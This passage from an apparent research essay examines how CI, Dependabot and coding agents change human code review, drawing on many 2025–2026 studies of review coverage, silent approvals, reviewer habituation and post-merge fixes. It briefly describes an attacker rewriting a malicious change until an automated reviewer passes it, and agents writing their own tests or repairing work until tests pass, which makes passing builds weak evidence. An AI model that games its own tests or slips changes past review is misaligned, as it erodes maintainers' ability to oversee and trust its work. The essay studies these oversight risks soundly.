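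Tests are the best-documented case. Spadini and colleagues examined more than 300,000 reviews in three projects that used Gerrit, a system that requires review before a change goes in. Test files were at least as prone to defects as production files, which contain the code that users run. Yet when a change included both, the odds of a reviewer commenting were 1.9 times as high for a production file as for a test file.

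Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on 68,892 pull requests from six large GitHub projects, all with at least one comment from a reviewer.

| What the pull request changed | Production files with comments | Test files with comments | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production code and tests together | 35.9% | 26.7% | 1.54 |
| Only one of the two | 39.3% | 38.1% | 1.05 |

Reviewers neglected tests mainly when they also had production code to review. When they had only tests to review, they commented almost as often as they did on production code.

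It's less clear that automation makes this worse. Across all six projects, the odds ratio rose by about 33% when they adopted GitHub Actions, but the estimate was so imprecise that the rise could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues then removed Visual Studio Code, where only 236 of the project's 24,796 review comments were on test files. In the other five projects, the estimated rise was 39% and unlikely to be due to chance. Dropping a project after seeing the results is risky, but the two estimates are similar, so it seems to have removed noise rather than contrary evidence. The drop in comments on tests was clear in two projects, Pandas and Spark. In three others, reviewers had rarely commented on tests even before the change.

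Evidence on dependency lists indicates that maintainers merged updates much faster than anyone could read the new library code. There is little evidence on workflow files beyond the tj-actions attack.

The phrase "for their importance" needs a measurable meaning. One option is to plant equally harmful faults in production code, tests, workflow files and dependency lists, and count how many reviewers catch in each. Equal detection rates would refute the prediction. Comments per changed line are easier to collect but much less convincing, since a one-line change to a dependency list may need no comment even after an hour of reading.

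### 5. People stop reading frequent prompts and alerts

This prediction has the strongest support. Developers commented on fewer than one in ten of Greenkeeper's issues, and those who restart flaky builds have learned that the failure usually goes away. The same thing happens outside software. According to research cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Parasuraman and Riley partly blame designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

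Unlike the older tools, an agent may stop to ask whether it can delete a folder or install a library. People can ignore a Greenkeeper issue, but the agent waits for an answer, and the easiest way to clear its question is to press "yes". If that becomes a habit, it lets the agent act, rather than just leaving a problem unsolved as ignored alerts do.

The prediction would be wrong if people refused dangerous requests as reliably after a hundred prompts as after five. A falling refusal rate alone wouldn't confirm it, because the agent's requests may have become safer.

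### 6. Freed attention does not move to design by itself

Some developers believe that continuous integration (CI) helps them focus during review. In the survey reported in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, only 25 of the 578 statements about CI and review mentioned better focus, for example on logic, security and design. These reports come from people who use CI, but people may misjudge where their own attention goes.

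Design was a minor topic in reviews anyway. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study of changes that noticeably affected a program's architecture (its large-scale structure), in which reviewers discussed that effect only 31% of the time. Sun and colleagues compared samples of review comments on test files from before and after projects adopted GitHub Actions, and report that reviewers talked less about defects and improving the tests after adoption. If automation had freed reviewers to think about harder questions, we might have expected them to discuss these topics more.

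In a flight study Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more deeply with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think ahead. So automation can free people for harder thinking, but it may take an emergency to make them do it, and reviewers rarely see a mediocre design in a pull request as an emergency.

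The evidence is weak overall, and most of it comes from failing to find the hoped-for shift. The prediction fails if design comments per pull request rise in teams that adopt agents, relative to teams that have not yet adopted them. Researchers should also count design discussions that happen before the agent starts, because a maintainer who spends an hour writing careful instructions may have reviewed the design before any code existed.

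### 7. Teams limit volume and add delay, mostly after an incident

The first half is well supported. Projects reduced the number of pull requests Dependabot could have open, checked for updates less often, asked for grouped updates and later added cooldowns. The second half is more doubtful, because these changes didn't require an incident. Projects limited volume because they were annoyed, and many added cooldowns after a configuration checker warned them.

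A more careful prediction is that annoyance leads teams to limit volume and security concerns lead them to add delay. Teams could also respond to agents by assigning more reviewers or by splitting up large changes so that people can read them. The prediction is wrong if these are the most common responses, or if most teams set their limits before agents cause trouble.

### How far does the comparison hold?

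CI runs the same tests on every change, and Dependabot edits version numbers. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), coding agents can break a complex goal into steps, choose and run tools, and revise their own work. This weakens the first prediction, because fewer of an agent's changes are routine and it is harder for maintainers to get used to them. A maintainer who has merged 200 version updates has seen much the same pull request 200 times, but an agent's next change could be a new login page.

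The same flexibility strengthens the prediction about tests and configuration. An agent asked for PDF export may write the feature, its tests, a new line in the dependency list and an edit to the workflow file in one pull request. Reviewers neglected tests in this kind of mixed change. The agent can also usefully hand a task to a person when it needs help, but then the agent decides which parts deserve human attention.

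Agents may also write the tests that check their own code. Suppose 100 of an agent's changes contain a fault. Tests written by someone else might catch 60 of the faults, while the agent's own tests might catch only 30, because an agent that misunderstands the task when writing the code will often misunderstand it in the same way when writing the tests.

| Who wrote the tests | Builds that pass | Faulty changes among them | Share of passing builds with a fault |
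|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| The agent | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |

When the agent writes the tests, a larger share of builds pass, so the agent appears more reliable even though a passing build is now weaker evidence that the code works. If people keep trusting passing builds as they did with CI, this strengthens the first prediction and makes the missing review more harmful. An agent that repairs its work until the tests pass makes the problem worse, because reviewers can't use build results to decide what to read when almost every build passes.

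It could also reverse the prediction about tests. A reviewer who knows that the agent wrote both the code and the tests might read the tests first, since they are often shorter and show concretely how the agent interpreted the task. Some people already review in this order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) found 1,188 reviews that covered all the test files before any production files, which was 29% of the reviews where this order was possible and the reviewer hadn't gone through the files alphabetically.

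The older bots posted numbers and tables, while an agent can explain in fluent prose what it changed and why. I think this difference strengthens the prediction about design more than any other prediction. A coverage figure doesn't assess the design, so a conscientious maintainer knows he still has to. But when an agent writes a paragraph on why the export code belongs in its own module, it looks as if somebody has already assessed the design. Such paragraphs probably also make it easier to approve a change without comment, because they answer the questions a reviewer would have asked.

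Accurate explanations can have the opposite effect. They can point reviewers to the riskiest lines and give them claims to check against the code, which helps them review it better in the same half hour. Bainbridge argues that a computer whose decisions people must monitor in detail should use methods they can follow, even if those methods are somewhat less efficient. But she also suspects that operators learn less about a process when a display presents it so well that they don't have to think.

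Finally, agents can improve within months. A team can go on distrusting a flaky test because the test won't repair itself, but a team that judged its agent in spring may be working with a much better one by autumn. The predictions that teams will review less and that silent approvals will rise could still hold, but they would be less worrying, because less review may be a sensible response to better code. Improvement could also reverse the prediction about limits, if teams that capped an agent's pull requests after a bad month remove the cap when the next model arrives.

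An agent can get better on average while getting worse at a particular task. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable and, in some conditions, later became less reliable. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% than if it had started at 75%. The task was much simpler than code review, but the result suggests that teams with a very good agent will be slow to notice if a new version is slightly worse at, for example, handling passwords.

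### What if an agent can do the reading?

I find one objection to the whole comparison hard to dismiss. CI can't judge a design, notice that a test checks nothing, or ask whether a photo gallery needs PDF export, but an agent can read code, so it could in principle do all three. It could also read the thousands of changed lines in a library update, which hardly any maintainer has time for, without losing concentration after half an hour. The mechanism described above depends on the signal leaving something out. If an agent can look at everything, human review could shrink as predicted while total scrutiny increases.

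The fair comparison is with how people actually reviewed code, and many of them merged changes once the automated checks passed. Suppose 100 faults reach review in a year, and human reviewers alone catch 50. The team adds an automated reviewer that can recognise only 90 of the faults and catches 80% of those. People come to trust it and catch only 10% of the faults it misses.

| Faults | Number | Caught by people alone | Caught with the automated reviewer |
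|---|---|---|---|
| The automated reviewer can recognise | 90 | 45 | 74 |
| The automated reviewer can't recognise | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 75 |

The team catches 50% more faults than before, even though human attention has almost collapsed. Whether this looks like a disaster or a success depends on whether a study counts only human comments or only faults.

Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm system itself isn't working, and the second row of the table shows why the question still matters. The team now misses nine of those ten faults instead of five, and the better overall result makes this harder to see. If the ten are clumsy wordings in the help pages, the trade is clearly worth it. But an attacker who can run the same automated reviewer can keep rewriting a malicious change until it passes, then submit it to a project where people have stopped checking.

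## How much human review do agent-written changes get?

By early 2026, people were reviewing agent-written changes about as often as human-written ones in most of the projects where researchers had compared the two. But the reviewer of an agent's change is often the person who asked for it, and reviewers write fewer comments per line than they did before agents arrived. Some figures are more alarming, and several of those come from one dataset.

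*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories. The data ends on 1 August 2025, only eleven weeks after OpenAI released Codex. A subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, also includes comments and reviews.

### An 84% that needs a comparison

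*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of those 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review. Only AI agents had commented on another 23%, so 84% showed no sign of human participation.

Human-written pull requests get about as little human review, so the low level of review for agent-written ones does not show a collapse in oversight. In the subset of repositories for which the dataset also includes a sample of human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of 9,616 agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of 5,574 human-written ones.

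The 84% is so high because people took part in only about 10% of the 23,980 agent-written pull requests in the other repositories, a figure found by subtracting one group from the other. People there may neglect agents' work in particular, or they may review very little of anything. The data include no human-written pull requests, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Even the 31% for human-written changes is probably far too low. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if somebody had commented, so a silent approval counted as no review. They also seem to have missed many written reviews. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores another 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines in separate tables.

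*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) counted both comments and formal reviews on human-written pull requests from largely the same repositories and months. Of the merged ones, 80% had feedback from someone other than the author. Merged pull requests may get more feedback than rejected ones, but that can hardly explain the gap between 31% and 80%. The 84% therefore mostly measures how rarely people write in the general discussion. The near-equal rates for agent-written and human-written pull requests may also hold only for that kind of comment.

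### Whose reading counts?

In Gao and colleagues' broader count, how often agents' pull requests got human feedback depended on which account submitted them. Some agents have their own GitHub accounts, while others work through a developer's. Of 4,751 merged pull requests from agents' own accounts, 83 (under 2%) had no human feedback. Of 19,263 that came through a developer's account, 79% had no feedback from anyone except bots and the submitter.

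Suppose the maintainer of the photo-gallery program asks an agent for PDF export, reads the result closely, comments on it and merges it. The study counts his comments as human feedback if the agent submitted the change from its own account. If the agent used his account, he is commenting on his own pull request, and the study counts no feedback, even though he read the code just as carefully. The agents and tasks probably also differed between the two groups, but this rule must account for much of the gap between 2% and 79%.

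In the same study, contributors with no earlier code in a project received the least feedback. Nobody but the submitter had commented on 87% of their merged agent-assisted changes. Many of these contributors may have been team members using a second username, rather than strangers whose code was accepted without discussion. The researchers didn't try to match usernames belonging to one person, and the changes took only about four hours to merge on average, even though a stranger needs a maintainer's help to merge a change.

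Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, ran into the same problem. Most of their paper builds a theory from developers' blog posts and forum threads, but it begins with a study of pull requests in 2,860 repositories that had used agents. The table gives the average across projects for merged pull requests.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
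|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If we treat the developer who invoked the agent as the author, someone else looked at 25% of agent-written changes and 48% of human-written ones. If we treat the agent as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent-written changes rises to 66%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

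For oversight, it makes more sense to treat a developer who reviews his own agent's code as its author than as an independent reviewer. He may notice faults that the code's writer would overlook, but if he misunderstood what the project needs when he wrote the request, he'll probably approve code based on the same misunderstanding. A rule that requires a second person also protects the project from one person's bad judgement or bad intentions, and that protection is lost if he is the only reviewer.

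Other evidence also points to one-person review. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) sorted agents' pull requests by how many people had reviewed them and how many had added code. They covered 25,264 pull requests from May to July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. In 78.9% of these, a single developer reviewed and changed the agent's code. The total is close to 90% if it includes cases where the only reviewer changed nothing. Small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests also mostly had one reviewer.

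All five categories that Raida and Hou used include at least one human reviewer, so their study can't show how many changes nobody reviewed. Raida and Hou must also have counted some kinds of involvement that Duma and colleagues left out. Without human-written changes for comparison, we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from agents, since many small projects have only one active maintainer anyway.

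Raida told Help Net Security that developers merged 81.2% of the single-reviewer pull requests and 80.3% of those that involved more people. A second reviewer may still help, since reviewers can improve a change without rejecting it. The merge rates are also hard to compare, because new features were most common in one group and bug fixes in the other.

### Did coverage rise or fall?

The AIDev studies describe a few months when most teams were trying agents for the first time. Agarwal and colleagues followed their projects until February 2026 and found that human review had become much more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February, the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for human-written changes. The median time to merge also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026.

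The early neglect came from a minority of projects. In every month, the median project reviewed nearly all of its agents' changes. The share of projects that merged all their agents' changes without review fell from 34% to 13%. Some teams probably became stricter, but the averages cover a changing set of projects, so part of the improvement could also have come from careful teams that adopted agents later. Individual reviewers may even have become less careful. The figures also count reviews by the developer who invoked the agent, and review by a second person grew only modestly.

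Bodkin and colleagues' study of prominent AI projects, which supplied the figures on comments per thousand lines, used a stricter measure that counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that received such a review stayed near 80% from early 2024 to June 2026. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower among changes with detected AI use.

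That gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests. For example, suppose a ten-person project reviews 80 of its 100 AI-assisted changes, and a one-person project reviews 50 of its 100. Coverage is 65% if the changes are pooled, but 77% if the projects are weighted by contributors. The lower coverage of AI-assisted changes therefore seems to come from projects where few people merge many of them. The comparison is also imprecise, because many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request and some of the "non-AI" changes must have involved AI.

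Human review was much less common for 42 accounts that submitted in bulk, which the study defines as merging at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters examined. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, less than 30% from February 2026, and 20% by June.

In totals calculated from the published monthly counts, coverage across all merged changes fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the bulk accounts, it was 77% in both periods. The decline therefore comes entirely from the bulk accounts, whose share of merged changes grew from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume, not AI use, so some may run ordinary scripts. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of bulk changes in June, so some of the decline comes from projects that entered the sample later.

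Review coverage fell more broadly at the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

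The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the company announced the goal.

Human review declined for other code as well as AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes the company had labelled AI-created with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were about equally likely to review either kind. By the end, the company was labelling around 90% of its changes as AI-created, so the unlabelled ones may have been unusual. Even so, the comparison suggests that reviewers had too many changes of both kinds to review.

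Reverts did not become more common as a share of changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that the revert rate misses many defects and maintainability problems.

| Study | Merged or submitted changes examined | What counts as human review | Agent-written or AI-assisted | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Popular projects, up to August 2025 | A comment, probably only in the general discussion | 30% | 31% |
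| Gao and colleagues | Popular projects, up to August 2025 | Feedback from anyone except the submitter | 21% through a person's account, 98% through an agent's | 80% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects that use agents, February 2026 | Any human review, including by the developer who invoked the agent | 88% | 86% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | AI projects, June 2026, without bulk accounts | A formal review by someone else | 71% | 79% |
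| He and colleagues | One company, April 2026 | Any human review | 68% of all changes, with no clear difference between the groups | |

Apart from Duma's unusually narrow count, the only very low figure in the table comes from mid-2025 and excludes the developer who submitted the agent's work. The open-source projects and the company also differ because the company had an output target, set no spending limit on AI tools, and eventually approved some changes automatically. Most open-source maintainers had no such target and could leave a pull request waiting. In the open-source data, the bulk accounts most resemble the company, and their coverage fell too.

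### Are routine changes the ones people skip?

The first prediction was that human review would decline first for routine changes that pass their tests, and that the gap in review between routine and unusual changes would be wider for agents' code than for people's. Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence. In projects that merged some changes without review, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share that skipped review ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to CI.

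Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. This fits the prediction, but the difference between tests and bug fixes would partly reflect timing if agents wrote a larger share of test changes early on. The rates pool the whole period, and review of agents' work was much rarer in 2025 than in 2026. A change to a test also may not be routine, since it can stop a project from noticing a serious fault.

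It's also unclear whether people skip review because the tests pass. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 6,819 agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted by August 2025. Only 22% had any review comments, even counting those from bots, and developers accepted about three quarters without changing the agent's code.

Cynthia and colleagues divided the developers into core developers, who had done the most work in their projects, and peripheral developers, who had done less. Core developers more consistently made sure that the tests had passed before accepting an agent's change, while peripheral developers were more likely to merge without running any checks. Those who did may have trusted the agent, tried the program themselves, or not worried much about a small project.

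The part of the prediction about kinds of change therefore holds up fairly well. The part about passing tests is still untested, because none of these studies compares how closely people review agents' changes when tests pass and when they fail.

### A click instead of a comment

The second prediction is that silent approvals, meaning approvals without comment, rise before review coverage falls, at least where projects require approval. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that drew a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed near 50%. Silent approvals therefore rose from about 56% to 69% of the changes that people reviewed.

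The percentages alone don't show how much more reviewing people were doing, so the next table applies the early and late percentages to a company that grows from 100 changes to 310. The results are approximate because the percentages and the growth figure may not start from the same month.

| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
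| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the growing number of changes. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for a fixed number of careful reviews and simply approved most of the rest. They may still have read some of those changes closely, especially if an automated reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems.

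Commented reviews shrank as a share of all changes, and changes with no human review made up most of the difference. This is the predicted substitution, but it didn't happen in the predicted order, in which silent approvals first rise and then give way to unreviewed changes. This case doesn't fully test the prediction because the company didn't require a person to approve every change.

The projects in Bodkin and colleagues' study followed the predicted order more closely. Outside the bulk accounts, coverage held steady while comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. The monthly figures show how much of that fall came from larger changes and how much from fewer comments.

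| Average for reviewed changes | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI | June 2026, detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Inline comments | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Inline comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

If changes had stayed at 366 lines, the comment rate would have fallen only to about 76% of its starting level, so most of the decline comes from changes getting larger. AI-assisted changes also had a lower comment rate than other changes in June 2026 because they were larger. Both kinds drew about 1.1 comments per change.

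The average sizes may overstate how much code reviewers had to read. A few very large changes can greatly raise an average, and the study counted generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have good reason to skim. If an agent adds a 5,000-line generated file to a pull request, the comment rate drops sharply even if the reviewers were careful.

The drop of about a quarter in comments per change is harder to explain away, because larger changes would normally give reviewers more to comment on. Automated reviewers may have made some of the comments that people would otherwise have made. The study also didn't count silent approvals, so it supports the second prediction only indirectly. Together with the company's figures, it makes it quite likely that reviewers are shifting from commenting to approving silently, but not that this shift comes first.

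### Telling the agent what to do

The third prediction was that people's comments would shift from assessing code to steering tools. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on the human-written ones.

Part of this difference comes from how they recognised steering, which was to look for comments that combine an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "rebase". A maintainer's request to rerun the tests therefore counts as steering if he makes it to Copilot, but as ordinary review if he makes it to a human contributor. A steering comment can also contain an assessment. A maintainer has to find the fault before he can write "Copilot, fix the blank last page in albums with an odd number of photos".

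The number of comments per pull request is more informative than their shares. For every 100 pull requests, people wrote:

| Kind of human comment | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 43 | 74 |
| Steering an agent | 17 | 1 |
| Commands to CI and other automation | 6 | 4 |

Agent-written changes drew 42% fewer ordinary comments than people's changes did. If reviewers had assessed agents' code as usual and only added instructions, the two figures in the first row would be about equal. Even if every steering comment contained a full assessment, agents' changes would have drawn about 60 useful comments per 100 pull requests, compared with 75 for people's.

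These counts don't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and "ordinary review" includes remarks like "thanks". They also seem to leave out comments on particular lines, where reviewers usually put detailed criticism. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for size in their sample and found more than 20 review comments per thousand lines on 28% of agent-written changes and 35% of human-written ones. That difference is in the same direction but much smaller.

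The company's data suggest the opposite. With author, month and size held constant, changes labelled as AI-created drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. He and colleagues didn't sort the comments by kind, so the extra ones could all be instructions. But the result makes it hard to argue that reviewers generally say less about AI-written code.

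Another finding weakens the prediction's assumption that maintainers would gain little from explaining themselves to an agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. When they did intervene, they mostly gave guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining context the agent lacked. Maintainers may do this because an agent that doesn't know the project's conventions will make the same mistake again.

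People steer agents through review comments, and in mid-2025 they seem to have written fewer ordinary comments on agents' work. It is still uncertain whether they assess that work less. To find out, researchers would have to classify the comments on individual lines and compare agent-written and human-written changes of similar size and difficulty.

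## Do reviewers relax because agents have earned trust, or out of habit?

Comparing agents' changes with people's doesn't show whether a reviewer who has approved fifty of an agent's changes reads the next one less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in *Habituation at the Gate*. They took the 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and put each person's reviews from seven months of 2025 in chronological order, 11,429 reviews in all.

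| Average per review | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of reviewers' histories to 13.5 hours in the second half. That delay includes the time a pull request spends waiting, so the increase doesn't show that anyone read for longer.

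The rise of 14.5 percentage points in approvals probably overstates how much a typical reviewer changed. When Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each reviewer's history with the second, the approval rate rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The tenths may also contain different reviewers. If the researchers pooled the reviews and sorted them by their place in each reviewer's history, the latest tenth contains only the busiest reviewers, who may have approved more from the start.

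### Did the agents' changes get better or easier?

All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more because the code improved. Yu and colleagues tested this by predicting each reviewer's approvals from both the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Approvals rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%, which suggests that experience matters more. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so the two effects are very hard to separate. Experience can also improve the code itself, because a maintainer who has given an agent fifty tasks has learned which ones it handles well and how to describe them.

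The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't simply getting smaller changes. They could still have been getting easier ones.

In January, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human-written changes in the same repositories (30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%). By June, the human figure had dropped to 29.1% and the agents' figure was about ten points higher, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. But the same pattern would appear if maintainers began giving routine jobs to agents. People would be left with the harder changes, so approvals would fall for people and rise for agents even if every reviewer kept the same standards.

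The decline in commenting may not be specific to agents, since Bodkin and colleagues also found a decline on changes with no detected AI use.

### Why fewer comments don't show habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for why reviewers relax. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserve more trust. They may be working through a growing backlog, which they eventually approve. Or they may have become habituated, with repetition reducing their scrutiny without evidence that less is needed. Bainbridge described a similar effect in plant operators, who stopped monitoring controls that had long worked.

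Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. Instead, reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review than before, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many.

One problem is that the approval rate and the number of comments per review are linked. GitHub lets a reviewer approve, request changes or just comment, and one pull request can collect several reviews. Suppose a maintainer leaves two comments on each of an agent's first two versions of the PDF export, then approves the third without comment. A third of his reviews are approvals, and he averages 1.33 comments per review. The agent gets its next feature right sooner, so he leaves two comments on the first version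 and approves the second. Half of his reviews are then approvals, and he averages one comment per review. He was equally careful both times, but the higher approval rate and fewer comments per review look like habituation.

A more basic problem is that someone with good grounds for trust would also inspect less. Suppose a careful reading takes 30 minutes and catches 60% of faulty changes, while a skim takes five minutes and catches 30%. A fault that gets through costs the team 30 hours. The careful reading takes 25 minutes longer, and the time it saves depends on how often the agent is wrong:

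time saved by reading carefully = share of faulty changes × extra share caught × cost of a fault

If 5% of the agent's changes are faulty, careful reading saves an average of 0.05 × 0.30 × 30 hours, or 27 minutes, per change, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. If the agent improves and only 4% are faulty, the saving falls below 22 minutes, and a sensible reviewer starts to skim. The reviewer would then approve more and comment less, as the reviewers in the study did.

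### How better agents can let more faults through

An agent that makes fewer mistakes probably also gets more work. In this example, the team doubles the number of changes after the agent improves.

| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 5 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Caught in review | 3 (60%) | 2.4 (30%) |
| Faults that get through | 2 | 5.6 |

The agent has improved and the reviewer has made a reasonable choice, yet nearly three times as many faults get through review. This is partly because there are more changes, but the share of all changes that are faulty and get through also rises, from 2% to 2.8%.

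If the reviewer had kept reading carefully, 3.2 faults would get through instead of 5.6. That would take about 83 more hours of reading a month and save 72 hours of repairs, so the team would lose time. But the figure of 30 hours per fault covers only the team's own time. If each fault also takes 30 hours from the program's users, careful reading saves 144 hours in total and is clearly worth it. The reviewer has little reason to notice this, because the users lose that extra time.

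So we can't tell habit from justified trust by counting comments. Researchers need to know how many faults the agents' changes contained, what share of them reviewers caught, and how both changed as the reviewers gained experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved.

### What happened after the merge

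The next best evidence is how often merged changes turned out to need repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined this in popular AIDev projects, mostly during the same months as the reviewer study. It looked for later changes that fixed the same files within 30 days, then used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. It found such a fix for 3.68% of agents' merged changes and 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (uncertainty range 1.10 to 2.39).

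By June, reviewers were approving agents' changes more readily than people's, although agents' merged changes needed fixing more often over the whole period. This is evidence against agents having earned more trust than people, but they may still have earned more trust than they had in January. Agents' changes may also have been fixed more often partly because fixes had become easier to make. In 69.6% of fixes to agents' changes, the same agent opened the fix, and a team with an agent at hand may fix small flaws that it would otherwise leave alone.

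*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a result more favourable to agents. In 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and the same number from people, the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or slightly less often. The agents' bug rate also fell significantly between the second and third quarters of the development period, as we would expect if growing trust was justified.

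However, the method is rougher. It treats any later commit with a word such as "fix" in its message as a bug fix, then traces the lines the commit changed back to whoever last wrote them. It can count trivial corrections as bugs and miss a fault that someone repairs only by adding lines, because there is no old line to trace. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they checked whether each fix repaired the particular change.

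At the company where automated review replaced part of human review, follow-up fixes became no more common, and reverts did not rise as a share of changes. But He et al. estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. At those rates, a team that used to make 5 reverts in 100 changes would now make 7 in 180. The share falls from 5% to 3.9%, but the team has two more failures to deal with.

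The opposite can happen when activity falls. In the open-source projects covered by *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9% after projects adopted AI tools. The higher share need not mean the code got worse, because average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 and the average number of bug fixes also fell slightly. The study found no evidence of a broad decline in code quality.

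### The harm that reverts miss

Teams usually revert a change when it causes an obvious problem soon after the merge, someone can trace the problem to that change, and undoing it is easier than repairing it. For example, if a new PDF export crashes a photo-gallery program, the maintainer will probably revert it within hours.

Many faults don't meet these conditions. If the export silently drops the last photo from some albums, users may not notice for months. By then, other features may depend on the export code, so the maintainer will patch it rather than remove it. A security hole can remain until somebody attacks it. Code that works but is hard to follow slows every later change, but it may never cause a failure that anyone traces back to it.

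The evidence against agents is strongest for this last kind of harm. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare 518 projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. Adoption was associated with about 18% more static analysis warnings and a 39% rise in cognitive complexity, a score for how difficult code is to follow.

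Some of this might come from agents producing more code, although the researchers controlled for project size. Projects that already used AI-assisted editors showed no clear increase in commits or lines added after they adopted agents, but their complexity still rose by about 43%. The study's design looks weakest for these projects, though, because their complexity was already significantly raised two months before adoption, so their code may have been getting more complicated anyway.

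The flat reverts are compatible with the rising complexity, since a change can pass its tests, stay in place for years and still make the program harder to maintain. But the complexity study didn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the code, so we can't tell whether reviewers missed the added complexity, decided the feature justified it, or would have accepted it from a person too.

### What would planted faults show?

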